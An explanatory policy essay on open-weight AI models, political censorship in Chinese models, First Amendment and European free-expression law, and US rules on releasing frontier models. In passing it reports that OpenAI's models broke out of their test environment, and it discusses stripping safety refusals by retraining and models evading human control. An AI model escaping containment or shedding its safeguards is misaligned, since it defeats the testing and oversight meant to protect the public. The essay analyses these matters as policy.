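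Can Rager, David Bau and colleagues later searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for topics it would not discuss. They found little sign of censorship, but a compressed copy, of the kind people use to save memory, produced refusals in line with Communist Party positions. Retraining had apparently hidden some of the old behaviour without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in safety training. The findings are similar because removing a refusal about Tiananmen Square takes much the same technique as removing one about nerve agents.

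Retraining works, though incompletely, and only for people who know about the slant and care enough to act. A company that builds a homework tool on a Chinese model because it is cheap has little reason to check what the tool tells pupils about Taiwan. Whoever retrains a model also has to decide what the right answers are. Perplexity's staff made those decisions for R1, and users had to trust them or retrain the model again.

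### Control over a closed model's answers

The developer of a closed model can change its answers for every user overnight, and outsiders can see only the result. Most of this control has nothing to do with politics, but it can have political effects. In the 2025 monitoring study, GPT-5 refused requests about politics and government more than those in any other category. OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate text-screening tool, flagged Chinese sensitive topics most often, including the one-child policy, usually for "violence". An American safety filter can therefore block some of the same history as a Chinese censor because that history is violent.

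A private company may legally do this. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and a company's choices about what to publish may themselves be protected speech. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that a law regulating the contents of the documents in which developers set out a model's values would raise First Amendment problems.

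The more serious worry is that officials will make demands in private. Since June 2026 the US government has in practice decided when some leading American models reach the public, under an unpublished framework. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that it is "easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding unconstitutional content directives" in return for approval. The left-leaning think tank does not report any such demand, but argues that outsiders would not know if officials had made one and that this administration has tried to influence AI output before.

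President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build in. The order covers federal purchases, where governments have wide freedom to choose, not private ones. But a developer that trains one model for everyone has a reason to fit that model to the federal contract, and each administration will have its own idea of neutrality. Even so, anyone can read the order, criticise it and challenge it in court, which would not be possible with a demand attached to a secret approval.

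The administration has also used security powers against a developer whose policies it disliked. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions. The dispute was over how the government could use a model, not what the model could tell the public, so it supports the centre's fear only indirectly.

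Developers could more easily resist demands about content if courts treated a model's answers as speech, but courts have not yet decided whether to do so. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, recounts that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech at that stage, and that the case then settled. Lyons thinks the First Amendment protects many such outputs.

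### Open weights as a remedy

A downloaded copy of a model does not change when its developer comes under pressure to alter it. A government that wanted the model to answer questions about an election differently would have to approach every host and private user, and some would refuse or talk to the press. People could therefore keep using the original version, even if few did.

Open weights protect against censorship only if the pressure to censor comes after a model is published. If it comes before, as with Chinese models, every copy is censored and users have to retrain the model to undo it. Most people also use whatever assistant came with their phone or office software, so whoever controls three or four popular services could shape what most of the public reads, even with dozens of open-weight models available.

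People in censored countries stand to gain the most from open-weight models. A model running on a laptop needs no internet connection and leaves no record on a company's server, so a student in Iran could ask it about banned books with less risk than on any online service. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so people there have to use state-approved services, get around the national firewall, or run a model themselves.

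But models that fit on a laptop contain less knowledge and produce more false claims than the best ones. Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware, and the authorities can easily find anyone in China able to supply it. China also blocks Hugging Face, so people have to get the files some other way. The most capable small models are often Chinese and slanted accordingly, unless somebody abroad has retrained them. Open weights therefore help a determined minority, and help them more than closed services can. The weights that matter most to these people are those of small models, which few governments want to restrict.

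### Asking permission to publish

A government that forbids the release of weights, or requires a licence first, may be imposing a "prior restraint", the American legal term for stopping speech before anyone hears it. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraint than of punishment after publication, because officials can suppress things the public never gets to judge. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

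Courts can make exceptions to free speech protections. In 1979 a US federal judge temporarily barred The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

A judge hearing a challenge to a restriction on weights would probably go through these steps:

1. Does the First Amendment cover the publication of weights at all? If not, the challenge mostly fails here.
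2. If it does, is the government restricting a message or a function? For a message, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. For a function, they apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing expression and no greater burden on speech than the purpose needs.
3. If developers need permission in advance, does the procedure protect them against delay and arbitrary refusal?

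### From encryption code to printed guns

The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a sensitive export and required a licence to post it online, and two academics sued. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, described both cases in a February 2026 opinion, which is attached to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

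In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled that encryption source code, the form that programmers write and read, was expression. The judges relied on evidence that cryptographers used such code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. They did not rule on object code, which is meant only for machines to read. They also found that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so its reasoning is instructive but not binding on judges.

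In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. But the judges said intermediate scrutiny should apply, because code also makes computers perform tasks, and they sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption export rules were constitutional.

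The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code can be speech when one programmer sends them to another. It still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban addressed what the program did.

The Third Circuit's 2026 case concerned files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence, and Defense Distributed, which published them, sued. The judges rejected a comparison between code and musical scores because no score has a purely functional use. They held that the First Amendment does not protect "purely functional code", and that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. They noted that a bank robbery is not speech even if it teaches onlookers how to rob a bank.

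Defense Distributed replied in its August petition to the Supreme Court that its files do nothing by themselves, and that a court should consider what code does only when weighing the government's reasons. It also argues that the Third Circuit's ruling openly conflicts with *Junger*. In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If the justices take the case, they could settle much of the law on model weights without mentioning AI.

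In an earlier round of the same dispute, Defense Distributed asked for an order letting it publish its files while its case against the federal government went ahead. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that the appeals court refused because nobody could recall the files once they were published. If the judges wrongly allowed publication, the harm to national security would be permanent, whereas wrongly blocking it would harm free speech only temporarily. A government defending a hold on frontier weights would surely make the same argument.

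### Are weights speech?

Opponents of treating model weights as protected speech argue that people don't write weights and can't read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine, unlike source code, which people use to explain ideas to each other.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, extends the argument to a model's answers. They argue that when a chatbot describes the mating habits of an obscure beetle that no one at OpenAI knows about, the description is not a message from anyone there. They see models as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than speech. They were defending SB 1047, a California safety bill from 2024, and thought it would survive a First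 Amendment challenge even if weights were partly expressive. They would object to a rule written so that no developer could satisfy it, or to a law forbidding models to criticise the government.

Paradis takes the opposite view of language models, arguing that a model's weights are data representing a huge body of human writing, which people select with care, as an editor selects pieces for an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. People can't read raw weights, but they can't read a raw digital photograph either until software decodes it. Paradis concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at the weights, though some national security laws survive it, and governments could still forbid particular dangerous outputs.

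The comparison with a photograph is not very convincing, because nobody chose a model's countless possible answers the way a photographer chose the one picture that decoding recovers. The audits of Chinese models are better evidence for Paradis. If a government can train its official view of Taiwan into a model's weights, weights can express a point of view, and a law that allowed only models with approved views would clearly restrict expression.

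Under the Third Circuit's approach, the answer might depend on who publishes and why. A university that releases a model so others can repeat an experiment is communicating with fellow researchers, much as Bernstein was. Miller and colleagues found 242 papers whose research required a model's weights, the kind of actual use the Ninth Circuit looked for. A company that publishes weights so customers can run a cheap coding assistant has a weaker claim.

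The disagreement may matter less than it seems for a narrow safety rule. A rule triggered by a model's measured hacking or weapons ability concerns the model's function, so courts following *Junger* or *Corley* would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government could then win with good evidence but could lose with poor evidence, particularly if equally capable weights were already public. It would have to prove much more under Paradis's approach and might have to prove nothing under the Third Circuit's.

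### The right to receive foreign models

Moonshot and Z.ai work abroad and can't claim First Amendment rights for what they publish there, but Americans who want their models may have rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The justices ruled that having to ask the government for such mail would deter people from reading it. Corliss Lamont, who brought the case, had been sent a copy of the *Peking Review*. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most regulation of technology, lists "Maoist propaganda" first among examples of disturbing speech that the Court has protected.

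If weights count as a publication, *Lamont* would be a serious obstacle to banning a Chinese model because of its politics. Americans have a right to read foreign propaganda, and that right would cover a model's answers.

The Court was more accommodating to the government in *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025. Congress had required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or face a ban in the United States. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They used intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law, because China might otherwise collect sensitive data on 170 million American users. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what users saw, but the Court did not base its decision on that argument.

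This reasoning applies much better to DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, than to DeepSeek's weights, which can run on an American company's machines without sending anything there. The government would need another reason to restrict the weights. Hidden security flaws or dangerous abilities might suffice, since neither concerns opinions. Citing political slant, the reason the Court avoided in TikTok's case, would invite comparison with *Lamont*.

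Existing statutes and regulations also protect some material. An essay in the Harvard Law Review on the June 2026 order against Anthropic notes that US export rules exempt widely disseminated software and that sanctions rules have a similar exemption for "informational materials". The essay treats both exemptions as expressions of First Amendment values. Courts relied partly on the exemption for informational materials when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, in 2020. The Commerce Department can amend the export rules without Congress, but only Congress can change the exemption for informational materials, because it is written into statute.

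### Licensing with First Amendment protections

Courts could take years to decide whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle considers the question unresolved but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway.

An established model for such protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The justices allowed such boards, but only under certain conditions. A board must decide quickly. If it wants to stop a film, it must go to court itself and prove its case, and the court must also rule promptly. Other rulings require clear written standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker.

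For model weights, this would mean a published list of dangerous abilities, tests with stated pass marks, and a deadline of perhaps a few weeks. An agency that wanted to block a release would have to show a judge its test results. The Center for American Progress asks for similar safeguards, including mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. EFF objects to export controls on models partly because officials imposed them without clear and fair standards, though it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules.

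These protections would expose most of the secret bargaining over content. An official who wanted a model to describe the president more favourably could not state that aim in a court filing. If courts eventually ruled that weights are not speech, the protections would still give developers a defence against favouritism.

The film-board rule creates a safety risk because it would let a developer publish a model if the agency missed its deadline, and nobody could reverse the release. Testing a frontier model for biological dangers can take longer than reviewing a film, and some of the evidence would be secret. Judges could extend deadlines for a specific, documented concern and hear classified evidence in private, as they already do in other cases. Treating silence as refusal would protect better against attacks, but it would also let officials block a model by doing nothing.

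### European free-expression law

European judges would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom and every EU member state, protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to the means of communication as well as the content, so the court could well extend it to a model. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), for example, it found that Switzerland had violated the rights of a company that wanted to receive Soviet television with a satellite dish.

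Most of the argument would then be about whether the restriction is justified. It must be based on a law whose effects people can foresee, pursue a legitimate aim such as national security or preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate. A European court would ask how much the model adds to the danger, whether a milder measure such as a delay or vetted access would be enough, and whether developers can appeal. The EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar guarantee.

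The European Court of Human Rights allows prior restraints, which block publication in advance, but scrutinizes them especially carefully. The leading case concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer. In 1991 the court accepted an order that stopped newspapers from printing the book's contents while they were still secret, but not keeping the order in place after the book was published in the United States. This distinction resembles the marginal-risk argument, which judges a model's release by the risk it adds to what is already available.

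European law gives governments more room to restrict foreign propaganda than *Lamont* does. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned broadcasts by the Russian state channel RT, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban as a proportionate, temporary measure against war propaganda. EU courts might therefore uphold a rule against a model that a foreign state had trained to spread such propaganda, while American courts would probably strike one down. This leeway would also make it easier for a European government to restrict a model merely because its output contained views the government disliked.

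### A model that informs and attacks

The three kinds of censorship are hardest to distinguish when the same model can give people valuable information and do dangerous things. Suppose volunteers retrain GLM-5.3, which builds software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, until it answers openly about Tiananmen Square, Xinjiang and Taiwan. They plan to publish the new weights for readers in China, but a democratic government wants to stop them, citing the danger of cyberattacks.

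A judge could check the government's motive by imagining two altered versions of the model. If the volunteers removed the hacking ability but kept the political answers, officials should let them publish. If they removed the political answers but kept the hacking ability, officials should still object. The government is restricting a tool if it passes both tests, and probably a message if it fails either. This works only if the test results are public or a judge can see them, which is why Vagle's concern with procedure matters.

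Readers would lose fairly little. A weaker model can explain what happened in 1989 almost as well, because doing so takes far less ability than breaking into a network. The volunteers could retrain a weaker model instead, and it would be easier to run in secret. This argument fails if the government sets its limit so low that it covers the weaker models too.

Some answers are both political information and a working attack. For example, a dissident may ask how the police monitor phones and how to defeat the software they use, and the same model would give that answer to a thief. Encryption raised this problem in the 1990s, when the code that Bernstein wanted to publish could protect both activists and criminals. A rule based on function would restrict this information along with everything else the model can do, so the government would have to show that the added danger justified the loss.

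It could hardly do so in this example, because attackers can already download the original GLM-5.3. Stopping the volunteers would block only the version that answers honestly about China, while the attack tool would remain available with its political slant.

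## How the United States treats American models

The developers of the strongest closed models are American, so the US government can impose release restrictions that no other democracy can. It chose not to until June 2026, when it restricted closed models but not American open-weight ones, even though weights cannot be recalled once published. Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Presidents have relied on executive orders, export law and private requests, while several states have passed their own laws.

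### Monitoring first

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make some developers report to the government. They had to describe their safety tests and how they protected the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb:

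operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. Most later American rules use the same threshold, so many open-weight models fall outside them regardless of their capabilities.

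Biden's order also asked for a study of models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA judged these models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to support restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, decide in advance what level of risk would justify action, and keep the ability to restrict weights if a model reached that level.

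The advice suited the models of 2024, but it was not legally binding and depended on officials noticing a dangerous model before its developer published it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature wanted to go further, and in August 2024 it passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other very large harms, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms.

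Two provisions worried developers of open-weight models. The first required developers to be able to shut their models down. Early drafts seemed to cover copies held by other people, which developers could not switch off, so legislators limited the requirement to models the developer controlled. The second made developers responsible for altered versions of their models, and responsibility passed to whoever did the fine-tuning only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the original developer would have remained responsible if someone had spent $200 to remove a model's safeguards.

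Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost when a smaller model might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, the milder law he signed a year later, which also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### The export rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to use export law to control the weights of some closed models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. The department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, mainly covered advanced chips, but it also added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled technology. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights to much of the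 world, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies.

The rule exempted published weights, in line with the general export exemption for published material. The department also judged that open-weight models were doing more good than harm at the time. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model as well, since restricting them would achieve little when a foreign army could download a better one.

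That reasoning is sound for any single file, but it made the control depend on what developers chose to publish. Each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models from the rule, and a company could have ended the control on its own model by publishing the weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, so companies never had to comply. Officials complained that the rule burdened American companies and offended the countries it had placed in a lower tier, objections that had little to do with model weights.

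Two months later the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which supported open models outright. According to the plan, open models have strategic value because they could become the standard in business and research around the world, and the choice between open and closed release is up to the developer. It proposed helping startups and universities get computing power. It also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks but did not make release depend on the results.

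### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed US AI politics. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has cited the model's hacking ability as her reason for backing a federal AI bill, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) in response on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later. The order requires agencies to strengthen government systems against AI-enabled attacks and work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

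Officials also had to draw up a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Under the order, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

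The limit only stops officials from treating that section as a source of licensing power. It doesn't remove powers they already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export law to block foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law suits sudden action because Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a general rule. The 2018 act also exempts most export decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

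The directive also went further than the abandoned rule of 2025, which covered the transfer of model weights. Anthropic kept its weights on its own servers and answered customers' requests from there. Commerce had long held that letting a foreigner use software remotely does not by itself export the software. If remote use of a model now counts as an export, the department can regulate almost every closed model with foreign customers.

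Commerce eased the controls in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide within three weeks.

The Center for American Progress calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of the June order. That is legally doubtful, because the order's limit never covered export controls, but it is a fair description of the policy, since a company deciding whether to join a voluntary programme now knew that the government could switch its product off within a day. The centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects that no public standard governed the decision.

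### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI restricted a model release at the government's request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. The company said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and that they had asked it to start with a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had wanted an open launch and called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

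OpenAI lost 12 days, which matters little if officials used the time to test for serious dangers. But a request gives a company nothing to challenge in court, and it leaves the public with no record of what officials asked for or why they were satisfied. OpenAI also had reasons to agree that had little to do with safety, including a Defense Department contract and the example of Anthropic two weeks earlier.

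The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. The Center for American Progress describes the arrangement as licensing without a statute. It warns that officials could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. It does not report that either has happened, but the secrecy makes both hard to rule out.

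The executive branch has kept adding requirements since then. In early December the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Why closed models and not open ones?

The August framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models. That summer, the government interrupted or delayed three closed models but asked for no comparable delay from Americans who publish weights.

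One reason for the difference is that American open-weight models were well behind Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, so they posed less danger. The Action Plan also treats them as a way to compete with China, and Brookings similarly argues that they are crucial to American leadership. A review could burden an open-weight startup more than OpenAI, since these startups already find it hard to raise money. If American developers published fewer open-weight models, many users would download Chinese ones. There are also legal reasons, including the export exemption and the likelihood of a First Amendment challenge.

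Amodei, by contrast, argues for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. An exemption for open weights also rewards companies for publishing their weights, the riskier choice. If two companies finish equally capable models at the same time, the one that sells access has to wait for government review, while the one that publishes its weights can go ahead at once. A company tired of waiting could even avoid review by publishing its weights, much as it could have under the 2025 export rule.

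The weakness of American open models supports the exemption less than it seems to. If the framework covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, it already excludes weak models, open or closed. Exempting open weights therefore matters only when an open-weight model reaches the frontier, which is when a review would be most useful. The concern about competition is a better reason for the exemption, though a short review deadline would address much of it.

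Because the text is secret, outsiders also cannot tell what counts as an open-weight model. A company might sell a model as a service for a month and then publish the weights, as Moonshot did with K3 after ten days. Officials would have to decide whether the exemption applies to such a model from the start.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Members of Congress have proposed replacing these improvised arrangements with a statute. Their bills build partly on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The table compares how each measure would affect a company that publishes weights, and it uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

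| Measure | Before publication | After publication | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Public report; outside assessment of the largest developers | Emergency orders against the developer and those acting with it | Introduced in the House in July; since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing; power to block | Emergency orders; liability for a model's unintended actions | Discussion draft |
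| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Power to block dangerous models | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Duty to build a means of shutdown | Shutdown orders | Introduced in the House in July |
| California SB 53 | Public report and safety framework | Incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Public safety framework | Incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
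| Illinois SB 315 | Public safety framework | Incident reports; yearly audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

None of the federal bills has become law. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress.

Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that another Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The bill's effect on publishers of weights would depend on what counts as care. A court might ask whether a careful developer would release a model whose refusals are so easy to remove.

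### What the FRONTIER Act requires before release

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On 23 July, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

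The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) covers open weights without naming them as a category. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits offering weights for download. Releasing the weights of a previously closed model can also count as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In either case, the developer must publish a report on the model, including its risk assessments and their results.

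A developer may publish that report "before, or concurrently with" the release, which is a problem for open weights. If officials find something alarming in a report on a closed model, they can still have the service stopped. But a developer of open weights could post the report and the weights at the same time, and officials would learn of the danger too late to prevent copying. Requiring the report two or three weeks before an open-weight release would close this gap with little added burden.

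The bill's heavier duties depend on a company's size, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; yearly compliance audit |
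| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A company must pass both tests to enter a higher tier. A startup that gives its models away could spend $3 billion on a frontier model, earn $40 million and still have to file only the basic reports. The revenue test favours developers who publish weights, because publishing brings in less money, though the test was presumably meant to spare small firms. The June draft would have exempted such a startup entirely, because it counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

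Outside assessors are the most likely to learn of a dangerous release in advance. They have access to the company's records, and if they find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Only very large developers need an outside assessor. Google and Microsoft would very likely need one, but most companies that specialise in open weights would not.

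The bill leaves unclear whether people who build on published models count as frontier developers. It counts the operations in the original training run together with those in any later fine-tuning by "the developer". A startup that fine-tuned a downloaded model already above the threshold might therefore qualify, even if its own training took only a few hours. But the bill also requires the developer to have used computing power above the threshold in training, which suggests the startup would not qualify. The agency writing the regulations would need to settle this, because otherwise many small companies could have to write catastrophic-risk reports.

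### Which risks count

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a serious crime or cyberattack, or evading human control.

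For weapons, the definition includes a test of marginal risk. It counts only help that is "not publicly available", and it excludes information that people can find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A recipe printed in a library book therefore doesn't count against a model that repeats it, but a recipe available only from other AI models still does. This partly addresses the OpenAI researchers' warning about judging each release only against the last.

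The answer is incomplete, because building a weapon takes practical help as well as information, such as finding out why an experiment failed. A developer could argue that such help is already "publicly available" once anyone can download a rival model that gives it, and courts might accept that argument. If Congress wants to judge a new model against a world without AI, it should specify that standard for both assistance and information.

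### Can a developer obey a shutdown order after publication?

Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if any of these posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making new findings. The developer could have a hearing within weeks, at which the government would have to justify the order. The developer could not go to court until the order was final, except on constitutional grounds.

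Officials can prevent a planned release this way if they learn of it in time. Suppose instead that a company publishes a model's weights on Monday, and by Friday government testers have found that the model can run an attack on power stations. The Secretary issues an order that afternoon.

The company must remove its download page, stop any service it runs on the model and halt further releases. The order also binds affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly "acts in concert or participation" with the company. A site that hosts the file on the company's behalf would probably have to take it down. A hosting firm that made its own copy on Tuesday and sells access independently has a good argument that it is not acting with the company. A person who downloaded the file and runs it alone can almost certainly keep using it, and so can someone abroad.

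An order under the bill automatically covers any model that someone produces by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original, as well as any later model whose training relied substantially on the original's outputs. But the order can be enforced only against the people it binds, and those don't include a stranger who owns an altered copy, even though the copy itself is covered.

The company can therefore comply fully and avoid the penalty of up to $10 million a day while the model keeps running elsewhere. It might also get the order lifted, because the Secretary must rescind an order if doing so would not create an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could argue that its own download page adds no risk once thousands of people have the file.

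The AI Kill Switch Act raises the same difficulty more sharply. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of their test environment. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Department of Homeland Security would hold this power, and leading companies would have to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend "their powerful AI systems" (Politico, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*).

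California's legislators chose to limit the shutdown duty in SB 1047 to systems that a company itself runs. A publisher of weights could meet that duty by being able to turn off its own servers, which would leave the published copies unaffected. If the duty had covered every copy, nobody who publishes weights could have complied, and it would have amounted to a ban on publishing any model the bill covered.

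The problem has no easy technical solution. A developer could add a program that checks for permission before the model runs, but anyone with the weights can run them using different software. Encrypting the weights so that they work only on approved chips might be more secure, but it would prevent users from altering the model freely, so the model would no longer be open-weight.

A ban on the most dangerous releases may be the right policy, but Congress should enact it openly, with a stated threshold. If Congress hides the ban in a requirement to build a switch, developers will learn what the law forbids only when somebody sues.

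### Approval and testing under MONITOR and SAFE AI

Rules that take effect before release avoid the problem of copies already in circulation. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. They think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. For open-weight models, almost everything would depend on the approval decision.

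The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations instead. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican sponsor, says the aim is to make companies show that they have done their homework before their models are widely used (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

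SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The announcement does not mention open weights, but this provision may affect them more than any of the testing rules. A closed developer can limit its liability by monitoring its model, while a publisher of weights could face claims over a copy that a stranger had retrained and connected to the internet. If the final text holds the publisher responsible for such copies, few companies would risk releasing a capable open-weight model. But if responsibility passes to whoever altered the model, victims may have nobody they can find or sue. SB 1047 divided responsibility by the cost of the fine-tuning, a clear rule that had little to do with how dangerous the altered model was.

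Timing is another weakness. The government would gain the power to issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of progress. During those months, the government could halt a closed model after release, but it would have to learn of an open-weight model's dangers before release, without the new testing system.

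### Limits on the President

The FRONTIER Act also reflects distrust of the executive. Under its July text, any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on those grounds. If this had been law in June, Anthropic would have had a strong case for written findings and a hearing.

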